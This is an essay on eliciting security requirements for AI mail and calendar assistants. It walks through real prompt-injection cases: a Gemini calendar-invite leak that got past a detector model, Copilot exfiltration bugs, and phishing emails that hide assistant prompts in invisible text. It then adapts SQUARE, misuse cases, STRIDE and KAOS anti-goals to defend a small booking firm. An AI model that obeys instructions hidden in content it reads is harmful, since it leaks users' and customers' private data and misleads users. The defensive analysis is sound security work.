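# Eliciting Security Requirements for AI Assistants That Read Private Messages and Act on Them

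## How these assistants work and how a message can take control of them

An AI assistant for mail and calendars is a large language model connected to one person's private data and to tools. The model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as searching mail, sending a message or deleting an event. A model without tools can draft a reply to a customer, but one with tools can also find the customer's message, check the calendar and send the reply while the user does something else. This access creates a security problem, because anyone who knows the user's email address can send a message containing instructions. The assistant will read the message and may carry out the instructions with the user's access.

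Before a team can defend a mail assistant, it has to decide what to protect. Software engineers call this requirements elicitation. The team finds out what the system must do and must never do, states each requirement precisely enough that someone can check it, and ranks the requirements because there is never time for all of them. This is harder than usual for mail assistants because of how they handle a single ordinary request.

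### One request from start to finish

For example, the owner of a small booking firm might get email from customers, keep appointments in an online calendar, and keep names, phone numbers and payments in booking records. The owner's AI assistant can read all three. It can also send email, edit the calendar and open web pages.

The owner asks the assistant whether anyone has requested a booking change this week and, if so, to move the booking. The application, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts together one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the owner's request, in that order. The model continues this text with a tool call, a line in a fixed format that requests a search of the mailbox. The application recognises the format, runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the end of the text. The model then continues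 the longer text. One of the messages is from a customer who would like to come on Saturday instead of Thursday, so the model writes a call to look up Saturday in the calendar, and the application adds Saturday's entries to the text. The model then writes a call to move the booking, a call to send the customer a confirmation, and finally a few lines to the owner about the change.

From the second step on, the model chooses each action based only on a single text that contains both the owner's words and the customer's. The customer's request for a new date led the model to check the calendar, though nobody had written a rule linking the two. In this case, the owner wanted the email to have that effect. The assistant could not do its job if incoming mail had no influence on its actions.

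Now suppose that the customer's email has a second paragraph, addressed to the assistant, which directs it to forward the week's bookings to another address. The paragraph arrives through the same search and lands in the same text. If the model's next continuation is a call that sends the bookings, the application will run it as it ran the others. This is indirect prompt injection: an attack that places instructions in content the assistant will read, so that the model follows them. (A prompt is the text a model receives. In the direct form of the attack, the attacker types into the prompt personally.)

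### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this problem to one in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could whistle commands to the switch. The telephone weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned the switch and a new standard, in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier describes SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of database code into a website form and the database runs it, as the same kind of weakness.

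Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent defence. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it processes instructions and data in the same way. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from trusted sources, or mark the passages that are data, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish instructions from data.

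Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that name its role: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and the output of tools. The tool tag is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but must not obey it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these tags affect the model's internal state. The study wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that internal state. Since the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. The study then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. When the tags were correct, the classifier gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure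 was 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked all of it as the user's words.

So the model's internal record of who is speaking depended mostly on the style of the text, not on the label. This matters for security because anyone can imitate a style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. That correlation could have another cause, but when Ye and colleagues changed only the style of an attack text and kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

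Not every hidden command works. In the same study, plain commands hidden in a web page succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts on every model except one small open model, where the rate was 26%. Training clearly helps, but Ye and colleagues argue that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks and not to track where text comes from. When the researchers changed how the injected text sounded, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The models they tested date from 2025, and current ones may well do better against the same texts. But Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

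In security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises teams to plan for a residual risk, the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. If the system's owner cannot tolerate that risk, the job may be wrong for a language model. No team can at present show that its assistant meets the most obvious requirement, "The assistant shall never follow a stranger's instructions." Useful requirements therefore have to concern what the assistant can do after a message has misled the model.

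### From the first paper to the Gemini calendar leak

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and people at first assumed the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea that the attacker could be somebody else in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that once an application fetches web pages, files or mail for the model, whoever wrote that material can reach the model without using the application. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser, by steering its answers with text on the page that human visitors could not see. In their classification, an attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to the victim, or trick the user into pasting it. A short first injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

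Greshake and colleagues wrote when assistants with access to mail were only beginning to appear, and some of their scenarios were forecasts. In one, an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out. Another was a worm, a message that makes each assistant that reads it forward it to more mailboxes. The first forecast came true in a commercial product within about two years. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found a way to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of private data, and "zero-click" means that the victim need not click on anything. In the same year, Nassi and colleagues used an emailed invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant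 disclose a target's location and switch on a boiler.

A later attack on Gemini is similar to the booking firm's situation and simple enough to follow in full. Miggo Security disclosed it in January 2026, when its head of research, Liad Eliyahu, shared the findings with The Hacker News. Miggo's *Weaponizing calendar invites* describes the steps.

1. The attacker creates a calendar event and invites the target. The invitation looks normal, but its description field contains instructions for the assistant, worded like a request that the user might make.
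2. Nothing happens for a while. The event sits in the target's calendar like any other.
3. The target asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether Saturday is free. To answer it, Gemini loads the relevant events with their titles, times, guests and descriptions, and the attacker's text comes in with them.
4. The model follows that text. It summarises all the target's meetings for a particular day, including the private ones, and calls the tool that creates calendar events. The summary goes into the description of a new event.
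5. Gemini tells the target that the slot is free. The attacker chose that reply in advance.
6. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see it.

Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the flaw. It had already been running a second language model to detect malicious prompts, but the attack evaded it. According to Miggo, this happened because no single phrase was suspicious. Legitimate users also ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and create events. The request was harmful only because of who had made it, which the wording did not reveal. The missing information was provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of content.

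Miggo describes the attack as needing no direct user interaction, which slightly overstates it, since the target had to ask Gemini something about the calendar. The last step also depended on how the target's organisation shared its calendars, and Miggo does not report how often the model complied. The booking firm would still have reason to worry, because its owner asks about free slots all day and routinely shares events with customers. Under the same conditions, a stranger who sent one invitation could obtain the names and appointments of everyone who had booked for Saturday.

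### What researchers have shown and what attackers have done

The Gemini leak was demonstrated by researchers, which proves that the route existed in a real product but is not evidence that a criminal ever used it. The same is true of ReLeak, the latest disclosure about Copilot, which Cato AI Labs published on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an email could make the assistant send out confidential data by any of three routes, that Microsoft had patched all of them by mid-November, and that Cato knew of no affected customers. News coverage can easily obscure the difference between a demonstration and a real attack. For example, Fadilpašić (2026) covered the same research under the headline *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, which suggests a live criminal campaign. A team that treats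 every such headline as an incident will overestimate how often these attacks happen, but it would also be wrong to dismiss them all as laboratory work, because attackers have started to carry them out.

The best evidence for email comes from the security company Barracuda, whose *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises Barracuda's October 2026 analysis of a phishing campaign that targets both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password, and opening the attachment would lead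 to stolen login details or malicious software. It also contained hidden instructions for the assistant. A person who overlooked the email might then see it presented as legitimate or urgent in the assistant's inbox summary, and go back to open it.

This attack works even if the assistant can't send or delete anything, as long as its owner trusts the summaries it writes. Barracuda gives another example that is even more relevant to a small firm, in which hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant add a false priority task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who follows it up wires the money to the attacker. Senders can hide such text in, for example, comments in the email's code, invisible lettering, or characters that take up no width on the screen.

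Real senders have put this text into real mail, but how much harm it has done is unclear. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and the account describes what the hidden text could make an assistant do without reporting how many assistants did it. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes a related trick. In a single week, the email security company Sublime Security saw a few dozen cases of phishing emails that contained masses of tiny, harmless text (in one case a whole romance novel), apparently to get the messages past AI-based spam filters. The engineer who described the trick had not seen it work, and it targeted a filter rather than an assistant with tools.

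The situation is similar for web pages, which the booking firm's assistant also opens. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers two studies from April 2026. Google searched an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase doesn't show how common such pages are, and counting them is difficult because, Google reports, its early searches returned an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them articles about prompt injection. The security company Forcepoint found a page with step-by-step instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, written for any assistant able to make payments. Much of the rest was pranks, attempts to influence search results, or instructions from site owners who wanted AI tools to behave differently on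 their pages. Khodayari's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also concludes that such interference is already present on the web, and describes it as a growing source of tension between automated readers and the sites they use. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of shared tools.

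The booking firm could realistically receive a customer's email with a hidden instruction in it. The most elaborate data thefts have so far been the work of researchers, but it is hard to say how long that will last. Researchers publish their methods, and attackers can also use AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, as Cato's team did for ReLeak.

### Goals, requirements and mechanisms

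Security engineers classify harms by the property an attack violates. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that nobody changes information or actions without authority. Availability means that the system and its data are there when users need them. The threats Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023 fit this scheme. Stealing personal data violates confidentiality, manipulating a summary to serve an attacker's purpose violates integrity, and injecting text that stops the assistant from answering violates availability.

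Real attacks often violate more than one of these properties. The Gemini leak was mainly a loss of confidentiality, but the attack also added an unrequested event to the user's calendar and gave the user an answer the attacker had written. If a message caused the booking firm's assistant to delete Saturday's appointments, the records would be wrong and the owner would have no schedule to work from when the first customers arrived. The properties are worth considering separately because a team that thinks only of leaks will overlook the false invoice and the empty calendar.

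To turn a named property into something it can build or test, a team needs to separate goals, requirements and mechanisms. The calendar leak shows how they differ. A security goal states what must be protected, and from what, before anyone chooses how to protect it. For the booking firm, one goal could be that the assistant must not disclose customers' bookings to people who are not entitled to see them. Few people would object to this goal, but it can't be tested as written.

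A security requirement is a checkable constraint on the system that serves a goal. For this goal, one requirement could be: *the assistant shall not create or change a calendar event that anyone besides the owner can see, unless the owner has approved the event's full text and the list of people who can see it.* To check it, a tester can fill a calendar with invented bookings, send an invitation with instructions in its description, ask the assistant whether Saturday is free, and look for a shared event that the owner never approved. If there is even one, the assistant fails. The requirement also has a drawback that is clear from its wording. If customers can see their own bookings in the calendar, the owner must approve every change of date, even a harmless move from Thursday to Saturday. The firm can decide whether to accept this before anyone writes code.

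A mechanism is how the system meets the requirement. The application could hold each calendar call and show the owner the exact event before running it. It could instead make every event the assistant creates visible only to the owner, and leave any sharing to the owner. Either could satisfy the requirement, and a team can replace one with the other without reconsidering what it wanted to protect.

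Google's detector of malicious prompts was also a mechanism, and it was running when Miggo's attack succeeded. A team that begins with "we need an injection filter" can install one and still leak its customers' appointments. A single requirement also doesn't cover a whole goal. The firm's bookings could also leave in an email, or inside the address of a web page that the assistant opens. One of the ReLeak routes worked much like the web address route, placing confidential data in the address of an image that Microsoft's search engine then fetched. A rule about calendar events would not have stopped it.

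## Established methods for finding security requirements and the assumptions that fail

Software teams' habit of specifying security mechanisms before security goals predates AI assistants. Mead, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008) noted in *Incorporating Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) into Standard Life-Cycle Models* that security requirements tend to be general mechanisms such as passwords, firewalls and virus scanners, while teams often neglect requirements specific to their own system. By then, researchers had published several better ways to start identifying requirements, but they had banks, universities and air traffic control in mind and did not have to plan for a component that might follow instructions in a customer's email.

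### SQUARE, a procedure in nine steps

*Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) Methodology* (Mead, Hough and Stehney, 2005) describes a complete procedure from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Requirements engineers, who may be consultants or the project's own developers, carry it out with the stakeholders, the people who have an interest in the system. For the booking assistant, these would include the company that builds it, the owner who uses it, and the customers, whose names and phone numbers are in the records.

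| Step | What goes in | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on definitions | Candidate definitions from published standards | Stakeholders, requirements team | A shared glossary |
| 2. Identify security goals | Definitions, candidate goals, business drivers, policies | Stakeholders, requirements engineer | Ranked goals |
| 3. Develop artifacts | Possible scenarios, misuse cases, templates, forms | Requirements engineer | Diagrams, scenarios, misuse cases and models of this system |
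| 4. Assess risk | Misuse cases, scenarios, goals | Requirements engineer, risk expert, stakeholders | Threats with their likelihood and consequences |
| 5. Choose an elicitation technique | Goals, candidate techniques, the organisation's expertise and culture | Requirements engineer | A technique and the reasons for choosing it |
| 6. Elicit requirements | Artifacts, risk results, the technique | Stakeholders, led by the requirements engineer | A first draft of the requirements |
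| 7. Categorise | Draft requirements, system architecture | Requirements engineer, specialists as needed | Requirements sorted by level, with other constraints set apart |
| 8. Prioritise | Categorised requirements, risk results | Stakeholders, led by the requirements engineer | A ranked list |
| 9. Inspect | The ranked list, an inspection technique | Inspection team | The selected requirements and a record of the decisions |

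The first step is to agree on definitions, because people in the same meeting can mean different things by one term. One stakeholder may use "access controls" to mean the policies on who may see what, while another means the software that enforces them. In step 2, the stakeholders write a single business goal in one sentence and about half a dozen security goals that support it. Step 4 is meant to keep teams from picking countermeasures without a reason, such as deciding on encryption before they know what problem it would solve.

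The requirements appear in step 6, where Mead and colleagues warn against two mistakes. The first is writing a requirement that nobody can check, such as improving the availability of a customer service centre. They replace this with a requirement that the system handle at least 300 simultaneous connections. The second is specifying an implementation instead of what the system must do.

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon tried SQUARE with three clients, an IT firm and two US federal bodies. One project produced one business goal, three security goals and nine requirements. The trials showed that teams could carry out the steps on real projects, but not that the resulting systems were harder to attack. SQUARE also leaves the team to think of the attacks. Step 3 calls for misuse cases and other models, but the team needs some way of coming up with their content.

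### Misuse cases and STRIDE

A use case describes, step by step, something a system should do for a user, such as moving a booking. Sindre and Opdahl's *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* defines its opposite, the misuse case, as a sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or one of its stakeholders. Whoever starts the sequence is a mis-actor. The analyst begins with the ordinary use cases, because a system can be misused only if it has uses, then adds the likely mis-actors and looks for ordinary functions that a misuse would employ. The written form has more than a dozen fields, most of which can stay empty at first. A fairly complete misuse case for the booking firm could look like this.

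| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Obtain other customers' bookings by email |
| Misuser profile | Anyone who knows the firm's email address; needs no account and little technical skill |
| Trigger | The owner asks the assistant to deal with booking requests |
| Preconditions | The assistant can read all booking records and can send mail to any address |
| Assumptions | The model follows the hidden instructions; the owner has not read the message closely |
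| Basic path | (1) The sender hides instructions in a booking request. (2) The owner makes the routine request. (3) The assistant finds the message. (4) The assistant looks up the week's bookings. (5) The assistant mails them to an address given in the message. (6) The assistant tells the owner that it has moved one booking. |
| Alternative path | The instructions arrive in a calendar invitation |
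| Capture points | Before step 4, when the assistant requests records of people who did not write the message; before step 5, when mail is about to go to an unfamiliar address |
| Worst-case threat | The sender has the names, phone numbers and appointment times of a week's customers, and nobody notices |
| Wanted prevention guarantee | No booking reaches anyone except the customer who made it and the firm |
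| Wanted detection guarantee | The owner can see every message the assistant sent, and to whom |
| Stakeholders and threats | Customers lose privacy and may receive fraudulent payment requests; the firm loses their trust |

The wanted prevention guarantee is nearly a requirement already, and it doesn't specify a mechanism. As a rough guideline, Sindre and Opdahl treat what the client wants never to happen as a requirement, and how to stop it as design. They list possible defences under capture points but leave the choice for later. They also point out that the true cost of a function includes the protection it makes necessary. If the assistant may write to any address, the firm has to pay for whatever prevents the misuse above, and dropping the function might be cheaper. Sindre and Opdahl had tried their form only on several small examples, and a misuse case can describe only an attack that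 somebody has thought of.

STRIDE is a checklist that helps a team think of threats to a system. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, and its letters stand for six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record proves), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers beyond one's own). The team first draws a data-flow diagram that shows the system's processes, data stores and data flows, the people and systems outside it, and the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. It then considers which of the six threats could arise at each element.

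An attacker could read or change appointments in the booking firm's calendar, or delete them all. The threat to the log of the assistant's actions is repudiation. If the log doesn't record which message led to a change, the owner can't settle a dispute with a customer who denies asking for it. An analyst can work through a small diagram in an afternoon, and a team that uses the list of threats is unlikely to consider only leaks.

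### Goals and anti-goals

KAOS, a goal-modelling method, is slower than working from a list of threat types but finds attacks that the list would not suggest. A KAOS goal states an intent that usually takes several agents (people, devices or programs) to achieve. The analyst breaks each goal into subgoals until a single agent can achieve each one. A final subgoal is a requirement if its agent is part of the new software; otherwise it is an expectation, which the software cannot enforce. In 2004, van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* added a second model for the attacker's goals, called anti-goals.

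The starting point is a set of general patterns. The one for confidentiality is

¬Authorized(ag, ob.Info) ⇒ ¬KnowsV_ag(ob.Info)

which means that an agent without authorisation for an object's information never knows the value of that information. In the booking firm the object is a booking, and the authorised agents are the customer who made it, the owner and the staff. Negating the pattern produces the first anti-goal: at some time, a person who is none of these knows a booking.

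The analyst then works upward to the attacker's larger aims by asking who would benefit and why, and downward to the details by asking how the attacker could do it. A downward branch ends at either an anti-requirement, which the attacker can carry out, or a vulnerability, which is a condition of the software under attack. Finally, the analyst identifies what the attacker can observe and control, and which operations the attacker would need to carry out the anti-requirements.

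Van Lamsweerde applies this to a web bank. An outsider who wants a matching account number and PIN can take one account and try many PINs, which banks usually prevent by limiting attempts to about three. The formal derivation also produced the reverse attack, in which the outsider tries one PIN on many account numbers. A limit on attempts per account does not stop this attack, and other researchers had reported a real case of it.

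For the booking firm, part of the tree looks like this:

- An outsider defrauds customers by posing as the firm (the larger aim)
  - An outsider learns who has booked and when (the first anti-goal), for which all four of these conditions must hold:
    - The outsider's text reaches the model, through any one of:
      - an email that the assistant finds in a search (anti-requirement)
      - a calendar invitation (anti-requirement)
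      - a web page that the assistant opens (anti-requirement)
    - The model can obtain other customers' bookings during the task (vulnerability)
    - The model follows the outsider's text (vulnerability)
    - The bookings leave the firm, through any one of:
      - an email to an address the outsider chose (vulnerability)
      - a calendar event the outsider can open (vulnerability)
      - the address of a page on the outsider's website (vulnerability)

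The tree's three ways in and three ways out combine into nine attacks, including the basic path of the misuse case above. The tree describes each attack in less detail than the misuse case does, but it shows which conditions the attacks share. If a request to move one booking gave the model access to only that booking, none of the nine would give the attacker the week's list.

When van Lamsweerde wrote, the underlying goal method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects, but the anti-goal version had been used in only four case studies. In one, an online CD shop, the derivation revealed a flaw known from reported attacks that let anyone who guessed an order number read the order.

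### Ownership, permission and delegation

The tree treats the bookings as the firm's to protect, although the phone numbers in them belong to customers. The modelling language i* (pronounced "i star") and the Tropos method built on it describe an organisation as actors who depend on one another for goals, tasks and resources. *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2005) uses an extension that also records who owns something, who trusts whom, and who has delegated what.

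They distinguish two kinds of delegation. Someone who delegates permission wants the other party to do at most what the permission covers, and someone who delegates execution wants the other party to do at least what the task requires. In their example, a student named Bob owns his academic record and permits Sam, who manages the university's IT system, to release only the relevant part of it. An administrator named Alice asks Sam for data on student performance and wants to be sure she gets it. The booking assistant is in Sam's position because the owner wants it to deal with every booking request, while each customer wants it to use their phone number only for their own appointment.

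Giorgini and colleagues write their models as logical rules that a program can check. Under one rule, a data owner cannot be confident about their data if permission has passed, anywhere along the chain, to an actor who is neither trusted nor monitored. Other rules find actors who hold a permission they do not need. Both checks are informative even when applied to the booking firm by hand. Moving an appointment takes one customer's record and the free slots, so permission to read the whole week's bookings fails the second check. The first check is harder to pass. A team that knows a message can mislead the model has no basis for calling the model trusted, so a trusted monitor has to watch what the model does. If the monitor is a second language model that reads the same text, the team needs a reason to trust that model too.

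### Arguments that a requirement holds

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) include such reasons in the method they describe in *Security Requirements Engineering*. They define security requirements as constraints on the functions of a system, which includes the people and equipment around the software. For each requirement, the analyst constructs a satisfaction argument. Its formal part derives the requirement from statements about how the parts of the system behave, and its informal part gives reasons to believe those statements. Some of the statements are trust assumptions, which are decisions to trust that some part of the world will behave as expected.

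Suppose the requirement is that the assistant shall disclose a booking only to the customer who made it and to the firm. The premises of the formal part could be that booking details can leave the firm only by email, and that the application emails them only if the recipient's address matches the one in the booking record. The conclusion would be that the details reach only the right customer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need support. The assistant can't edit booking records, but the owner can, and might enter a false address after reading a manipulated summary of the kind Barracuda described. The other premise is wrong, because the assistant can also send details out in a shared calendar event or a web address. The argument fails until the team constrains those tools too. Haley, Laney, Moffett and Nuseibeh note in their book chapter *Arguing Satisfaction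 of Security Requirements* that constructing an argument can expose missing and inconsistent assumptions in this way.

When preventing a harm is impractical, Haley and colleagues allow secondary goals, such as detecting and repairing a breach, to stand in for the original requirement. The original requirement stays in the document, which suits a system with a known residual risk because readers can still see what the team wanted. Haley and colleagues tested the framework in an air traffic control project, where people could assume that a message about a flight would not reprogram the software that displayed it. That assumption fails for an AI assistant, because the text of a message can change what the assistant does.

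### Attackers who never use the system

These methods usually assume that an attacker operates the system in some way. The sample misuse case in the SQUARE report has tick boxes for the point of entry (network, host or application) and for access rights, from low-level user to system administrator. These categories poorly fit a customer who attacks a booking firm by sending it an email. The customer never logs in and does nothing after pressing "send". The owner sets off the attack by asking the assistant about this week's bookings.

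This is easy to fix. The entry-point field needs new values, such as the body of an email, the description of an event or the text of a web page, and the mis-actor becomes whoever wrote the content. The owner's request belongs in the existing trigger field, which Sindre and Opdahl kept partly because a virus might activate at a set time. They also allow a misuse case to cover the whole business, so it can show an outsider dealing with staff as well as computers. This suits an assistant that answers mail, since it is in much the same position as a member of staff.

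### Data that gives orders

A deeper problem is that the model may treat data as a command. A data-flow diagram shows the arrow from the mailbox to the model as information, but a customer can hide instructions in an email. This attack fits awkwardly into STRIDE. The nearest category is elevation of privilege, because the customer gains the use of the owner's access. The customer isn't spoofing anyone, and there is no tampering because the message arrives as written. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection will classify it as elevation of privilege, but one who doesn't could go through the whole diagram, specify signed and encrypted mail, and miss it.

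Giorgini and colleagues' rules have a similar gap. An email that directs the assistant works like a delegation of execution from the sender, but nobody in the firm agreed to it, so nobody adds it to the model. The checking program treats anything it cannot derive as false, so it will not report a problem.

The anti-goal tree includes the weakness as the third of its four conditions, but the team then has trouble finding a countermeasure. Van Lamsweerde lists about ten. The bank example uses the most direct one, a new goal that the software shall not have the vulnerability. For the booking firm, this becomes a requirement that the model shall never follow instructions in a stranger's text, and no team can currently show that its model meets that requirement. Another countermeasure is to take the attacker's action out of the attacker's control, but the firm would then have to refuse mail from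 strangers and would lose its new customers.

Other countermeasures on the list still work. To replace a vulnerable agent, the team could have ordinary code, rather than the model, fill in the address on every confirmation. For mitigation, it could let the model obtain only one booking per request. These measures act on the second and fourth conditions but not the third. The method is therefore usable, but the team has to learn from another source that one leaf of the tree has no direct remedy.

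Satisfaction arguments handle this problem best because an analyst who relies on the model to ignore instructions in mail has to write that down as a trust assumption and defend it. The experiments by Ye and colleagues are strong evidence against that assumption.

### Behaviour that varies and actions nobody listed

Haley and colleagues want requirements that allow a yes-or-no judgement of whether the system behaves appropriately in a given situation. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that an agent (a language model that chooses and carries out actions) can take different paths on different runs, and that changing a prompt, a model or an interface can affect behaviour developers had already accepted. One successful test of the booking assistant is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on the next run.

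KAOS can accommodate such a component. It already treats what the analyst needs from people, who are not perfectly reliable either, as an expectation. A team can treat the language model the same way, even though it is software, and assign requirements only to the ordinary code around it. "The model ignores instructions in mail" is then an expectation that will sometimes fail. "The application sends no booking details to an address outside the booking record" is a requirement, which the application either meets or does not. How often the expectation fails still affects the risk, and van Lamsweerde's paper left open how to include such probabilities in a KAOS model.

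The assistant's actions are also harder to predict. The team writes the basic path of a use case beforehand, but the model produces the assistant's path one call at a time as it runs. The team knows which tools the model can call, but it can't list every order in which the model might call them or everything a call might contain. Some calls also have effects that their names don't reveal. For example, opening a web page sends a customer's phone number to the site if the address contains it. A mild form of this problem came up in the SQUARE trials in 2005, when some clients had no diagram of their system because its users more or less determined the set-up.

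Constraints on functions work better here than descriptions of paths. A rule about what the assistant may send through the mail tool applies to every sequence of calls that ends with that tool, including sequences nobody imagined. Misuse cases are still useful as illustrations and for designing tests, but no collection of them will be complete.

### What is left of the nine steps

SQUARE's steps for agreeing on definitions, identifying goals and choosing an elicitation technique need no change. The glossary needs some new entries, but the booking firm's goals would be much the same if a human receptionist handled the mail. The artifacts and the risk assessment need new inputs, including content as an entry point, the real effects of each tool, and measured attack success rates. The attacker's skill is a poor guide to those rates because anyone can copy a working message. Prioritising can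 proceed as before once those figures are available.

Eliciting requirements works for constraints on the application but fails for requirements about which instructions the model obeys. The categorising step also needs to change, because Mead and colleagues treat architectural constraints as anomalies that the team should ideally have caught earlier. For an assistant, an architectural constraint such as "the component that reads strangers' mail shall have no means of sending anything" may be the only protection that holds. The team should keep it and record which goal it serves, so that a later developer can replace it with something equivalent.

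SQUARE ends with an inspection, after which the team issues the final document. Inspectors can still find ambiguities in the booking assistant's requirements, but any evidence that the assistant meets them goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so the inspection no longer works as the last step. The 2008 report by Mead and colleagues also fits the nine steps into spiral development, in which a team repeats its cycles of planning, risk analysis, building and review. Repeating the steps suits an assistant better than a single pass.

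### Two adaptations for agents

Little work has adapted these methods to language models. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents across five stages of development, and requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions. Two papers from 2026 are directly relevant, but only one is about security.

*4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) began with a failure at a bank. The agent had access to all the data, but when a manager asked why a region's completion rate was only 80%, it gave more figures without explaining the cause. Yu and Zhao blame the specification and argue that existing goal models cannot supply a better one, for three reasons. First, goal models assume that agents behave consistently. Second, they treat obstacles as exceptions, while a language model needs "must not" rules as primary constraints. Third, they produce specifications for code, while a language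 model needs a prompt.

The first reason is largely right, although KAOS has always included human agents. The second does not hold for van Lamsweerde's method, which starts from a prohibition on unauthorised knowledge. The third would be dangerous for a mail assistant if a team took it literally. The last of 4D-ARE's five layers lists boundary constraints, the things the agent must not do. Like the other layers, it goes into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the model may follow the customer's email instead. The booking firm could use the fifth layer to collect its prohibitions, but the application would have to enforce them. Yu and Zhao present the method as a preliminary proposal for decision support, supported by one industrial pilot.

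The other paper, *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), is by a different Yu and explicitly addresses prompt injection. It uses i* models, which separate functional goals from softgoals, qualities such as security that have no clear-cut test for success. Yu counts how many softgoals each task affects. A call to the language model affects four: security, cost, reliability and observability. Developers tend to scatter the code for such concerns throughout a program. In ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, Yu found security code in 104 of 200 files and three different versions of the check that keeps the agent inside its permitted folders, so developers might fix one version and miss the others. Yu proposes writing each measure once, as an "aspect" that runs at every relevant call, and offers twelve patterns for doing so.

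The booking firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its rule about who may see a booking has to apply across the mail, calendar and web tools, and if each tool has its own check, the three could easily become inconsistent.

One of the twelve patterns is Prompt Guard. Its softgoal is to resist manipulation, which Yu divides into detecting injection patterns and responding to a detection. The detection tasks are to match known attack templates, notice attempts to override the agent's role or system prompt, and flag disguised encodings. The response is to log the attempt, reject or clean the input, and alert the operator. By Sindre and Opdahl's guideline, everything below the softgoal is design, because it describes one particular way of getting what the client wants. The pattern lacks a level between the softgoal and the design, a checkable statement of what must not happen. An assistant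 could implement the whole pattern and still leak a calendar, as Gemini did while Google's detector was running.

The pattern ends in a mechanism, probably because Yu set out to connect goals with ready-made code. Another pattern, Tool Scope Sandbox, is closer to a requirement. It confines the agent to listed folders, commands and web domains, and a tester can check that no call goes beyond the list, however an attacker words the message.

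The evidence for the pattern language is more about how code is organised than how well it resists attack. Yu rebuilt ZeroClaw's rate limiting across eight functions, replacing about 195 lines with eight. In the goal analysis, Yu also marked prompt protection as absent from ZeroClaw and counted this as a gap that the method found. But the same paper mentions that the latest version had added defences against prompt injection, so ZeroClaw may lack only a separate module for them.

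The booking firm could still use Prompt Guard to help meet the requirement that no booking reaches anyone except its customer and the firm. A tester would then judge the assistant by whether any bookings reached anyone else, not by how many suspicious phrases the filter caught.

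## Deciding what the assistant may do at all

The surest way to stop the booking assistant from leaking other customers' appointments is not to give it access to them. This requirement limits the assistant's scope, which covers the data it can reach, the tools it has, and how much it may do without asking. Scope comes before the other security requirements because a stranger who misleads the model can use whatever access the assistant has. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes current best practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

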